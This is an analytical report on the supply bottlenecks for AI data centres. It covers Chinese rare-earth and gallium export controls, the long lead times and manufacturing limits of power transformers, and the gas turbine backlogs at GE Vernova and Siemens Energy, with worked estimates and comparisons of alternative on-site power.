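In the first nine months of 2026, China exported 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. Japan's total imports fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. By these figures, Japan roughly tripled its purchases from other countries, including South Korea, which itself buys yttrium from China. Even so, Japan's imports fell by nearly 700 tonnes, and Japanese users had to draw on stocks, use less or stop some production.

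American imports of gallium, by contrast, more than doubled in 2025, to about 25 tonnes, although China's ban was in force for most of the year. Primary producers outside China made only about 9 tonnes in total, so the rest must have come from recycled scrap, old stocks or Chinese metal, some of which probably passed through other countries. The average import price rose by about 30%, so the ban made gallium more expensive for American buyers but did not stop the supply.

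Germanium was in between. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, but imports of germanium dioxide, much of which comes from Belgium and Canada, rose by more than half. Combined imports fell by about a quarter, from 32 to 24 tonnes. The average price of the metal in Europe doubled.

The IEA reports that the April 2025 controls forced some carmakers to slow or temporarily halt production. In February 2026, executives at two North American companies that make yttrium coatings told Reuters that they had paused production. One had begun refusing smaller and foreign customers to save material for larger ones, including engine makers, according to the version of the story in the Taipei Times (2026). In Japan, Mitsui Kinzoku, which turns Chinese yttrium into coating material for chipmaking equipment, said in August that it had none to spare for export. Its customers include companies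 in China, so the controls are also hurting China's chip industry.

There is no sign yet that China's export controls have reduced the supply of accelerators or turbines for AI. When Jackson, Lampert and colleagues asked turbine makers for Reuters in November 2025, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries reported no problems, Siemens Energy reported no direct impact, and GE Vernova did not answer. A year later, the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said its production was unaffected. These companies have reasons to play down problems, but their statements are plausible because shortages usually reach small suppliers first and large manufacturers often hold stocks.

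The size of those stocks is the main uncertainty. In November 2025, six industry sources gave Reuters estimates ranging from one to twelve months of consumption. Thirteen months later, large manufacturers are still running, so either the stocks were bigger than most of the sources thought or enough new material has arrived to stretch them. In October, the Financial Times reported Japanese warnings that shortages could disrupt chip, car and defence production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan's industry minister denied that supplies were so low, but the government doesn't publish the size of its reserves.

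### How long will the leverage last?

Chinese officials have already used licences in bargaining. In October 2026, the commerce ministry said it was ready to keep helping European buyers get rare earths and hoped Europe would resolve licensing cases involving Chinese companies in return (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026). American officials raised rare earths again in trade talks on 6 November. Whether China still has this leverage in five years depends on how fast others can manage without its refineries.

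Japan's experience suggests developing a source of rare earths outside China takes a long time. China cut rare earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and the next year the Japanese trading house Sojitz began working with Lynas, an Australian miner with a refinery in Malaysia. Sojitz received its first dysprosium and terbium from Malaysia in October 2025, 14 years later, and still gets no yttrium from there. But for most of that period China was selling rare earths cheaply, so buyers had little reason to pay more for another source.

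Companies are developing sources of yttrium outside China. Lynas plans to produce it in Malaysia by 2028. The Belgian company Solvay expects shipments from Brazil of mixed rare earths containing yttrium to begin the same year, for processing in France. In November, USA Rare Earth delivered the first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado. The IEA finds that China's share of rare earth refining fell slightly in 2025, while the refining of most other minerals became more concentrated. These markets are so small that a few successful plants could change them.

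However, company announcements are often too optimistic. The American company ReElement told Reuters in 2025 that it would be making 400 tons of yttrium oxide a year by March 2026. That output would have covered most of the 470 tons the United States imported in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with a price of $1,650 a kilogram eight months later.

Substitutes are also being developed, but engineers have to test them carefully before using them in turbines. Advance.hr's *Stari premazi kao zamjena za kineski itrij* (2026) describes how Canada's National Research Council and its industrial partners are retesting coating recipes from the 1970s and 1980s that contain no rare earths, in the hope that modern production methods will improve them. The Swiss company Oerlikon Metco already sells some such coatings. American suppliers are mostly trying substitutes on less critical parts.

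Smuggling is harder to measure. A tonne of yttrium oxide bought in China would sell in Europe for over $1.1 million more than it cost. The Rare Earth Observer, an industry newsletter, reports a Chinese accusation that some domestic companies have helped forge labels, and adds that offenders risk severe punishment. The gallium figures suggest that some metal does get through. But if smugglers were moving large amounts of yttrium, competition among them would have narrowed the 125-fold price gap.

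New refineries outside China could also be undercut on price. The IEA estimates that refineries cost 20% to over 150% more to build outside the dominant supplying country and about 50% more to run. China could relax its export controls and let prices collapse just as the new refineries open. It can make 1,600 tonnes of gallium a year but made only 900 in 2025. One year of that unused capacity equals about 37 years of American consumption. Because private investors know this, many new projects depend on governments to guarantee a minimum price or buy for stockpiles.

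The users of the metals could easily pay for the extra security. If the coatings of a large gas turbine needed 50 kilograms of yttrium oxide, the oxide would cost about $82,000 at the November price in North America, while the turbine costs tens of millions. According to the IEA, a tripling of rare earth prices would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1%. But turbine makers and cloud companies usually buy finished parts, and the coating firms and refineries that need long-term contracts are several steps further back in the supply chain.

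China's leverage over yttrium and the other heavy rare earths will therefore probably stay strong until at least 2028. After that, it will depend on whether buyers and governments keep paying for more expensive refineries once Chinese supplies are cheap again. China's leverage over gallium and germanium already looks weaker, since American buyers found other supplies of both during the ban. For AI, the most dangerous measure would be the suspended review of exports for advanced chipmaking, because it would let China refuse supplies to particular fabs and equipment makers while still selling to everyone else.

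## Electrical transformers: why they take years to get

No country dominates the supply of transformers as China dominates that of gallium. About 260 companies make power transformers in some 400 factories, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, which summarises a 2026 report by the consultancy Rystad Energy. Even so, American buyers wait more than two years for large units, and a data centre can't draw power from the grid without a transformer.

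### What transformers do, and why grids need so many

A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil produces a magnetic field that keeps reversing, and the changing field induces a voltage in the second coil. The voltages are in the same ratio as the numbers of turns:

V₁ / V₂ = N₁ / N₂

A unit that lowers 345 kilovolts to 34.5 therefore has ten times as many turns on its high-voltage side.

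High voltage lets a line carry the same power with less current. Grids use three-phase power, in which three conductors carry alternating currents that peak one after another. If voltage and current are in step, the current in each conductor is

I = P / (√3 × V)

To deliver one gigawatt, each of the line's three conductors must carry about 1,670 amperes at 345 kilovolts, or 16,700 at 34.5 kilovolts. Together the conductors turn 3 × I² × R watts into heat, where I is the current in each conductor and R is its resistance. If R is 1 ohm, the line loses 8.4 megawatts at 345 kilovolts, less than 1% of the power it delivers. At 34.5 kilovolts the same line would lose a hundred times as much, about 840 megawatts, and would overheat long before it carried that current.

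Electricity therefore changes voltage several times on its way to a server. A generator step-up transformer at the power plant raises the voltage for transmission. Substation transformers, which the industry also calls power transformers, connect lines of different voltages and lower the voltage for local use. Distribution transformers, on a pole or a concrete pad near the customer, lower it a final time. Distribution transformers make up nearly 98% of American transformer demand by number of units, according to *Transformer troubles*, by Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Almost every kilowatt-hour flows through one, according to *How many transformers will the US distribution grid need by 2050*, from NREL, an American national laboratory.

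A one-gigawatt campus needs a few large substation transformers at its edge and many smaller ones beside the server halls. If it has its own gas plant, it may also need step-up transformers.

Engineers rate transformers in volt-amperes, and a gigavolt-ampere (GVA) is roughly the capacity to carry one gigawatt. In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) assume that each gigawatt of new generation needs 1.1 GVA of step-up transformers, 2.25 GVA of transmission transformers and 2.32 GVA of distribution transformers. They add 1.25 GVA for each gigawatt of data centre demand. A campus connected directly to a transmission line avoids most of the public distribution equipment, but even without distribution transformers, a new gigawatt plant and a new gigawatt campus would together need about 4.6 GVA by these ratios.

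### How a factory makes one

Most large transformers need a new design because utilities run different voltages, have different sites and set their own specifications. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a US Department of Energy presentation, puts the average at about 1.3 units per design. The factory has to draw up the plans and get the buyer's approval before it can start building.

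Workers build a transformer's core from thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. Steel mills roll and heat this steel so that its crystals line up and it magnetises easily in one direction. An insulating coating on each sheet limits stray currents that would heat the core.

The windings are copper conductors wrapped in paper. Winding a large coil is slow and requires experienced workers, because a small fault in the insulation can destroy the finished transformer. Thomas and colleagues report that manufacturers cite labour shortages as a key reason for not raising output. Copper wire may also be a bottleneck, since few suppliers make it to the required specifications.

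The paper that insulates the coils absorbs moisture from the air and insulates poorly when damp, so the factory dries the assembled core and coils in a vacuum oven. It then seals them in a steel tank and fills the tank with oil. Engineers then test the transformer at voltages far above normal, including pulses that imitate lightning. If it fails, workers may have to open it and rewind a coil. The largest units weigh about 400 tons, so delivery can require special railcars and months of route planning.

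A manufacturer can't speed up transformer production much by adding a night shift of inexperienced workers. The winding shop, ovens and test hall all have limited space, and a delay in any of them holds up the units waiting behind. Transformer manufacturers also benefit less from repetition than chip foundries do, because they rarely make the same product twice.

Making a large transformer still takes far less than three years. According to *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026), buyers typically received one in 7 to 14 months before the pandemic. Much of the extra wait today is time in the queue before production starts.

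### The only American maker of core steel

The United States has one producer of grain-oriented electrical steel, AK Steel, owned by Cleveland-Cliffs. Thomas and colleagues say this forces many transformer makers to buy the steel, or partly finished cores, abroad. A new producer would have to master the rolling and heat treatment, then persuade transformer makers to test and approve its steel. Using scrap would not avoid the rolling and heat treatment, because ordinary remelting destroys the steel's crystal alignment.

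The quality of the steel is also disputed. Better grades waste less energy as heat each time the magnetic field reverses. *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026) argues that a modern grid needs more modern steel. In *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Gordon (2026) wants the government to buy enough domestic steel to keep production going and to support investment in better grades and a second supplier.

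Losing the American mill would hurt domestic transformer factories but would not stop the country's supply, because imports provide about 80% of its power transformers and most of those probably contain foreign steel. The mill matters more as a backup in case a war or trade dispute interrupts imports. A single mill is a weak backup, since an accident there could happen during the same crisis.

### How long buyers wait and what they pay

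The table gives Wood Mackenzie's estimates for the United States. The lead times are averages for the second quarter of 2025, counted from when the manufacturer receives the order.

| | Generator step-up | Substation | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 143 weeks | 128 weeks | not given |
| Growth in demand since 2019 | 274% | 116% | 30–80% |
| Rise in unit price since 2019 | 45% | 77% | 78–95% |
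| Gap between annual demand and supply | not given | 30% | 6–10% |
| Share imported | not given | 80% | 50% |

POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026* gives a lead time of 144 weeks for step-up units. People still quote that figure and the 128 weeks, although both are well over a year old. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) already recorded a ten-week fall in the lead time for power transformers that quarter. Over the longer term, average lead times rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*.

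Newer evidence suggests waits have stopped growing but have not fallen much. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026), published in May, still puts lead times above 12 months for most power transformers and above 24 months for the largest. Power Peak Digest's summary of the full report says lead times barely rose over the previous year, though some factories quote three to six years. According to pv magazine (2026), the consultancy PwC gives a maximum of four years for high-capacity units. In November, the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) gave an average of 2.5 years, which may be the same 128-week figure expressed in years.

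Prices have levelled off too. Rystad's indices for transformers and switchgear rose by only 1 to 3% in 2025. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers*, a 2024 draft by the US government advisory council NIAC, had found that prices were up 80% since the start of the pandemic. Higher steel and copper prices explain part of that increase, but scarcity also let manufacturers charge more. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that suppliers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled.

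AI companies can easily afford these prices. Recent European contracts for medium-sized power transformers cost $30,000 to $35,000 per megavolt-ampere. At the higher price, 1.25 GVA of transformer capacity would cost about $44 million, while a one-gigawatt AI campus costs tens of billions. "Transformers will first be delivered to whoever can pay the highest premium," Dvorkin says in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). Small utilities would then wait longer or pay more, and their customers would cover the extra cost.

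Data centres also need switchgear, which had an average lead time of 44 weeks in mid-2025. Medium-voltage switchgear cost about 50% more than in 2021. A project that finds a transformer quickly can still have to wait for circuit breakers.

### Why supply fell behind, and whether there is a shortage at all

Data centres are only one cause of the surge in demand. Demand for step-up units grew fastest, mostly because every new solar or wind farm needs at least one (Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, *Mind the gap*). Utilities are also replacing old equipment. About 55% of the distribution transformers in service in the United States are more than 33 years old.

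American manufacturers had little reason to prepare for this. US electricity use fell by 1% between 2010 and 2020, and making transformers required expensive factories and earned low margins. Only eight US-based companies made high-voltage units in 2022, according to Behr's *How a transformer shortage threatens the grid* (2022). *Low-Energy Fridays*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, partly blames federal policy, arguing that it gave manufacturers good reasons to delay investment even as the shortage grew. Thomas and colleagues give this some support. They found that manufacturers were reluctant to expand because they doubted that demand would last, partly because Congress was cutting support for clean energy.

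Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker interviewed by POWER magazine, denies there is a shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation unit of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings, and that the real obstacle is utilities' habit of buying from the same few manufacturers. Tarver adds 12 to 15% to the factory price, so he profits when buyers believe him. He also starts counting later than Wood Mackenzie does, after design and approval.

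But Rystad's findings support part of his argument. The world's factories can make about 4,700 GVA of power transformers a year, and Turkey, China, South Korea and India have capacity to spare for export. The Chinese manufacturer JSHP has reportedly delivered 765-kilovolt units to the United States in a year. American buyers are short of capacity at manufacturers that they have approved and that tariffs don't make too expensive. Double-ordering probably also makes the gap look larger than it is.

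Utilities have good reasons to be careful when buying transformers. A substation transformer should last for decades, and if one fails and there is no spare, the replacement may take years. A new supplier also has to meet standards for testing, cybersecurity and domestic content. Data centre companies can take more risk with the equipment they own, and they can order the same design for several sites.

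### The Johns Hopkins study

In a November 2026 study in *Cell Reports Sustainability*, Yao and Dvorkin, engineers at Johns Hopkins University, estimate whether the United States can get enough metal for the grid equipment it will need each year until 2030. The study covers transformers, the converters that connect solar farms, wind turbines and batteries, backup power systems in data centres, and electric-car chargers.

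They start with forecasts of new power plants, data centres and electric cars, and add the equipment that will wear out. The share of a given year's transformers still working at age t is

S(t) = e^(−(t/α)^β)

For transformers under normal conditions, α is 49.6 years and β is 4.6, so half last longer than about 46 years. Under the harsher conditions of the pessimistic case, half last longer than 39 years.

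They then calculate how much metal the equipment needs. A grid transformer takes about 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per GVA, while one in a data centre takes less than half as much steel but four times as much copper. A model compares these needs with the metal that trade and industry data suggest will be available. If there is too little, the model allocates it first to matching sets of equipment for the whole grid, then to grid transformers, then to power-plant equipment, and last to data centres and car chargers.

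Electricity demand grows by 1.8% a year in the baseline scenario and by 2.8% in the high-growth scenario, which also assumes that every data centre now under construction or in advanced planning opens by 2030, along with 30% of those in early planning. The trade disruption scenario adds a 70% cut in metal supplies from countries outside America's main alliances and trade groupings, apart from a few neutral states.

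| Share of 2030 demand unmet | Baseline | High growth | High growth with trade disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid transformers | 0% | 14.5% | 25.0% |
| All equipment in the study | 16.0% | 28.5% | 36.2% |

The headline figure of 25% therefore assumes both very fast growth and a severe disruption to trade. Dvorkin said in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) that transformer shortages were likely by 2030 even without the most aggressive growth. The study's baseline supports this only for transformers inside data centres, for which 40% of demand goes unmet. Grid transformers run short only in the high-growth cases.

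In Yao and Dvorkin's high-growth scenario for 2030, equipment for data centres and car chargers together makes up about 15% of the total shortfall (41.6 of 269.6 GVA). Tuddenham and Trapnell both report that data centres could cause up to two-thirds of the shortfall, but the study gives no such share. Its closest figure is 67%, which is the proportion of demand for data-centre and car-charging equipment that goes unmet. Data centres also cause part of the shortage of grid transformers and power-plant equipment, because they need new generation, but Yao and Dvorkin don't calculate how much.

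Yao and Dvorkin chose the model's order of priority to protect the grid, and they warn that this choice is part of why transformer shortages appear late in the results. If data centres outbid utilities, as Dvorkin expects, real shortages will fall more on the grid and less on AI than they do in the model.

Copper is the first metal to run out in every case Yao and Dvorkin test, starting in 2027. That result is doubtful, because their model has no prices and gives grid equipment roughly its historical share of the metal. At $12,000 a tonne, the copper in one GVA of grid transformers would cost about $0.8 million, while the transformers themselves cost at least $30 million in the European contracts. Manufacturers could therefore pay far more for copper and outbid other industries. When Yao and Dvorkin make 6.75% more copper available, the overall shortfall drops only from 28.5% to 26%, and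 steel becomes the limiting material by 2030.

The model also treats steel as a single material, of which the United States supplies 79% in 2030, so it can't show what would happen if the country's only electrical steel mill closed. It leaves out factory space and skilled labour, so real shortages could appear earlier than it predicts. It is mainly useful for showing that transformers, converters and backup power systems all compete for the same metals.

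### Chinese transformers and the fear of sabotage

Most American transformer imports come from friendly countries. Mexico accounted for 34% of their value in the year to July 2026, according to the Climate Leadership Council. China is still one of the larger suppliers. Mexico, South Korea, Europe and China together provided 70% of American imports of the largest units in 2025.

The security dispute began with worries that a Chinese manufacturer could hide a back door in a transformer and use it to disable the equipment remotely. In 2019, federal officials sent a transformer made by the Chinese company JSHP, intended for a substation in Colorado, to a national laboratory for inspection. In 2025, ChinaTalk's *Gridlocked* still described such back doors as rumours. Federal rules now discourage Chinese content in power projects that depend on clean-energy tax credits.

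Gordon would restrict foreign parts that can communicate remotely and treat steel cores and copper windings separately. This makes engineering sense because a core and its windings can't receive a command, while the electronics that monitor a transformer, control its cooling or adjust its voltage may be able to. A buyer could get the core and windings from China and fit controls from elsewhere. Testing would still have to catch deliberate physical defects, though factories already test for accidental ones.

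His distinction doesn't remove the risk that China will stop selling. The Climate Leadership Council points out that factories in Mexico or South Korea may themselves depend on Chinese inputs, and that China's suspended rules on foreign goods containing its rare earths set a precedent for restricting those inputs too. None of the Chinese export controls described above covers transformers or their steel, so the threat is hypothetical for now. A cutoff would mainly lengthen the queue at other manufacturers and delay the data centres at the back of it.

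### What could shorten the wait

Tariffs meant to bring production to the United States have also made it more expensive. In 2025, the United States imposed duties of up to 50% on copper and extended its steel and aluminium tariffs to hundreds more products. American factories therefore pay more for imported cores and wire, and foreign transformers also cost more. Boucher and colleagues estimate that tariffs could raise the prices of some products by more than 20%. An extra 20% on $44 million of transformers would hardly matter to an AI company. Delay does more harm, because tariffs push buyers away from foreign factories with spare capacity and into the queue at American ones.

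Gordon recommends lower tariffs on metals and components, along with tax credits for making transformers. The credits would cost taxpayers money but would support domestic factories without raising the price of their materials. Lower tariffs would give the American steel mill less protection from cheaper imports, so the government would need to support it in another way, such as through the purchases Gordon proposes.

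Manufacturers are already building. POWER magazine counts nearly $2 billion in North American commitments since 2023, including these three plants:

| Company and site | Investment | Product | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | $150 million | Large power transformers | Early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | Three-phase transformers | 2027 |
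| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | $457 million | Large power transformers | 2028 |

Rystad expects the world's transformer manufacturing capacity to grow by over 10% by 2028, with the United States accounting for 35 to 40% of the increase. That implies at least 165 GVA of additional American capacity a year, more than the 107 GVA shortage of grid transformers in Yao and Dvorkin's high-growth scenario. Factories would still need metal and trained workers to use the added capacity.

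Forecasts differ on how much this will help. Rystad thought in May that peak lead times could ease within a year. Gordon expects the shortage to last through 2030. Both could be right, since waits can fall by several months and still be far longer than in 2019. Boucher and colleagues predict that the shortage of step-up transformers will shrink from over 700 in 2025 to 140 in 2030, partly because weaker support for renewable energy means fewer solar and wind farms. But Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of pad-mounted three-phase transformers, which data centres need in large numbers, to get worse.

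Standard designs would help existing factories produce more. If engineers spend 1,000 hours on each design, a factory that builds an average of 1.3 units per design needs about 770 hours of design work for each unit, while one that builds ten needs 100. Distribution transformers have the most room for standardization, since utilities order more than 80,000 configurations. The Energy Department spent much of 2024 discussing simpler specifications with manufacturers and utilities, and by April 2026 it was working on a pilot with a few volunteers. Progress has been slow because a utility that changes its transformer design may also have to change its foundations, spare parts and repair procedures.

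The lack of standard designs also makes a national reserve difficult. Gordon doubts that the government could usefully stockpile large transformers, because a spare built for one substation may not fit another. He favors helping small utilities join the industry's schemes for sharing spares. Reserves work better for simple units such as pole-top transformers. Many utilities stockpiled these in 2022 and 2023, which must have lengthened the queue at first, but their later orders fell enough for lead times to ease.

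With sensors, utilities could put more load on transformers already in service. A transformer's safe load depends on its temperature, so on a cold or windy day it can carry more than its fixed rating. In Yao and Dvorkin's high-growth scenario, if this extra capacity reduced the need for new transformers by 10%, the 2030 shortage of grid units would fall from 14.5% to 5%. Utilities would have to monitor the temperature closely, because overheating ages the insulation.

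Solid-state transformers, a longer-term option, use power electronics to raise the frequency of the current so that the core can be smaller. For a given voltage, number of turns and magnetic field strength, the core's cross-section is inversely proportional to the frequency, so going from 60 to 6,000 hertz could in principle reduce it to a hundredth. The core needs a different material, because grain-oriented steel loses too much energy at high frequency. Some designs can supply the direct current that servers use, which would remove a separate conversion step in the data centre. In December 2024, the Energy Department selected nine projects on solid-state and other new designs, for a little over $20 million in total.

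Solid-state transformers would replace some electrical steel with power semiconductors, which have their own supply problems and tend to wear out sooner than copper coils. They are most promising at the medium voltages inside a campus. For the rest of this decade, developers will probably need a conventional transformer to connect to a 345-kilovolt line.

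## Gas turbines and the alternatives to waiting for one

A developer who faces a long wait for a grid connection can generate power on site instead, usually by burning gas. But large gas turbines also have a waiting list. By July 2026, GE Vernova, the biggest American maker, was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

### Why so few companies can build a large turbine

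A gas turbine works like a jet engine, except that it turns a generator instead of pushing an aircraft. A compressor squeezes air to about 20 times atmospheric pressure, burners heat it, and the hot gas expands through rows of blades that drive both the compressor and the generator. A large modern machine turns about 42% of the fuel's energy into electricity. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust also boils water for a steam turbine. If the steam turbine converts 36% of the remaining energy, the whole plant has an efficiency of

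0.42 + (1 − 0.42) × 0.36 = 0.63, or 63%

Hotter gas yields more work from each kilogram of air, so engineers have been raising the temperature for decades. The gas now reaches the first blades at about 1,600°C, some 250 degrees above the melting point of their nickel alloy. Cooler air from the compressor flows through passages inside each blade and out through tiny holes, forming a protective film over the blade's yttrium-stabilised coating.

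The blades also have to withstand enormous forces. A large turbine on the American grid spins 3,600 times a minute, or 377 radians per second (ω). At a distance r of one metre from the axis, the acceleration is

a = ω² × r = 377² × 1 ≈ 142,000 m/s²

The spinning blades undergo an acceleration about 14,500 times that of gravity, so a five-kilogram blade pulls on its root as hard as a 72-tonne weight. Hot metal under such a load slowly stretches and cracks, mostly along the boundaries between its crystals. To avoid this, foundries grow each of the hottest blades as a single crystal. They pour molten alloy into a ceramic mould and draw the mould slowly out of the furnace, so the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A corkscrew-shaped channel at the base lets only one crystal through. The process takes hours, and one stray crystal can ruin the blade.

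Two American companies, Howmet and Precision Castparts, dominate this kind of casting, and both also supply aircraft-engine makers. The rotor needs large, flawless forgings, which only a few steelworks have the presses to make. A turbine company that wants to double its output therefore has to persuade its suppliers to expand too, while airlines compete for the same castings.

A newcomer also needs a record of reliability, because lenders are reluctant to finance a power plant with an unproven turbine. GE Vernova (2026) reports that the 130 units of its largest model, the HA, have run for more than four million hours in total. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility already made forgings and had built other companies' turbines under licence when it began developing its own large model in 2013. Even with this experience, it took ten years to bring the first one into commercial service.

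By rough industry estimates, GE Vernova has about a third of the world market for large turbines, and Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan have about a quarter each. The ranking changes from year to year. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,400, well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Calculating the index by the makers' home countries gives nearly the same figure, whereas a single country has almost the whole gallium market.

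### How long is the queue?

GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbines under contract at the end of June. According to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report, the company signed 52 gigawatts of new agreements in the first nine months of the year and expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by year-end. It began the year with 83 gigawatts and had probably shipped about 14 by the end of September, which implies that roughly 121 gigawatts were under contract at that point.

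By the same arithmetic, GE Vernova signed about 20 gigawatts in the second quarter and only about 10 in the third. *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026) also reports a slowdown in turbine orders. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, and the company was still signing contracts about twice as fast as it was shipping turbines.

Siemens Energy had a gas turbine backlog of 69 gigawatts at the end of June, after taking orders for 15 gigawatts in three months and shipping 6, according to *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). By the end of September, the company's total backlog, including grid equipment and wind turbines, had reached a record €164 billion.

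The simplest estimate of the queue is

waiting time = backlog ÷ annual output

GE Vernova expected its output to reach an annual rate of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter. At that rate, its June backlog of 116 gigawatts would take 5.8 years to build, and the 130 gigawatts it expects by December would take 6.5 years. Siemens Energy's backlog of 69 gigawatts would take 2.9 years at last quarter's pace of 24 gigawatts a year. This estimate is rough because shipments vary a lot from quarter to quarter, but it is close to the "three years or more" that the company's executives quote.

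The estimate for GE Vernova is too long because the company is expanding. It plans to make 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. Suppose that it makes 20 in 2027 and 27 in 2029, and stays at 30 after 2030:

| Year | Output (GW) | Total from the start of 2027 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 | 20 |
| 2028 | 24 | 44 |
| 2029 | 27 | 71 |
| 2030 | 30 | 101 |
| 2031 | 30 | 131 |

On this schedule, GE Vernova would deliver all 130 gigawatts by the end of 2031, in five years instead of six and a half. If its suppliers can't keep up, the wait will be longer.

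Much of the backlog is also tentative. Of the 83 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 40 were orders and 43 were slot reservations, according to a transcript from MarketBeat (2026). A reservation holds a place in the factory's schedule for a customer who may not yet have a site, a permit or a loan. If half of the 130 gigawatts are reservations and half of those lapse, 97.5 gigawatts remain and the queue ends about 13 months earlier. Some customers in the backlog also aren't really waiting, because they ordered turbines for plants they don't plan to open until 2030.

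A developer who orders a turbine today may therefore get it sooner than the backlog suggests, by taking over a slot another buyer has given up, but developers can't count on this when planning a campus.

### Why the makers are expanding cautiously

Turbine makers have expanded for a boom before. American power companies built around 200 gigawatts of gas plant in the first half of the 2000s, far more than they turned out to need. Turbine orders collapsed after 2001, and many customers cancelled. Demand fell short of expectations again in the late 2010s. Siemens announced about 6,900 job cuts in 2017, mostly in its power and gas business. The next year General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, wrote off about $22 billion in its power division.

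The turbine shortage is also very profitable for manufacturers. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) links the rise to buyers reserving factory slots years ahead. Siemens Energy more than doubled its profit margin to 12.4% in its latest financial year and announced up to €9 billion in additional share buy-backs (*Alle Finanzziele erreicht*, Windkraft-Journal, 2026). GE Vernova returned $3.9 billion to shareholders in the first half of 2026. Both companies could afford to build more factories than they are building.

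In November, Siemens Energy said that elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035. Its executives did not expect the American midterm elections to slow orders from data centres, and other industries with long-term growth were buying turbines too (Penrod, 2026). A turbine maker has good reason to tell investors this. If its managers were certain of it, though, they would probably spend more of the €9 billion on production, because a factory that opened in 2029 would have at least six years of high demand.

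So far, the makers' forecasts have been too low. In October 2025, GE Vernova expected to have about 70 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, but it reached 83. In January 2026 it forecast about 100 gigawatts for the end of 2026, and it now expects at least 130. Raising output from 20 to 30 gigawatts in four years is also a substantial increase for a heavy industry. The companies are acting as though the boom is real but may not last as long as a new casting works.

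### What a developer can buy instead

The table compares a large combined-cycle plant with the main alternatives. Delivery times and purchase costs are rough industry figures from 2025, and waits for popular equipment may have grown since. The fuel costs assume gas at $4 per million British thermal units (Btu) and efficiencies of 62% for the combined-cycle plant, 38% for small turbines, 46% for piston engines and 55% for fuel cells. One megawatt-hour equals 3.412 million Btu.

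| Option | Delivery | Cost per kilowatt | Fuel per megawatt-hour | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | 3 to 5 years or more | $2,500 | $22 | Three turbine makers |
| Small turbines | 1 to 3 years | $1,500 | $36 | Aircraft-engine suppliers |
| Piston engines | 1 to 2 years | $1,800 | $30 | A few American and European makers |
| Fuel cells | Under a year | $3,500 | $25 | Mainly one American maker |
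| Solar panels and batteries | 1 to 2 years after permits | $7,000 | None | Chinese battery cells |

**Small turbines** are often adapted jet engines of 30 to 60 megawatts, which can arrive on trailers. They use more fuel, but an AI company can afford it. For a one-gigawatt campus, paying $36 per megawatt-hour instead of $22 adds about $120 million a year, which is little next to the cost of the campus. Small units also need less backup. Keeping a one-gigawatt site running with two turbines out of service takes five 400-megawatt units, or 2,000 megawatts, but only 22 50-megawatt units, or 1,100 megawatts. In practice, the site would need some more small units, since more than two of the 22 may be out of service at once.

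The shortage of castings also affects small turbines, because their blades come from much the same foundries. Demand is strong enough to attract aircraft companies. In December 2025, Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner, announced an order from the data-centre developer Crusoe for 29 42-megawatt turbines based on Boom's unfinished aircraft engine. Neighbours may also object to the turbines' noise and pollution. ServerNews links to a report that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI could be fined $6.1 million over the construction of a data centre in Mississippi and faces a new court case over gas turbines.

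**Piston engines** work like truck engines but are much larger, generating up to about 20 megawatts each. The main makers include Caterpillar of the United States, Wärtsilä of Finland and Jenbacher of Austria. They need no single-crystal blades, so they avoid the turbine industry's worst bottleneck. A one-gigawatt site would need at least 50 of the largest engines, plus spares, and they would require frequent maintenance.

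A fuel cell turns gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, has said it can deliver 50 megawatts in 90 days. Fuel cells cost more to buy than the other gas options, but they use less fuel than small turbines or piston engines. Bloom's type of fuel cell also often depends on yttrium or scandium, which China exports only under licence.

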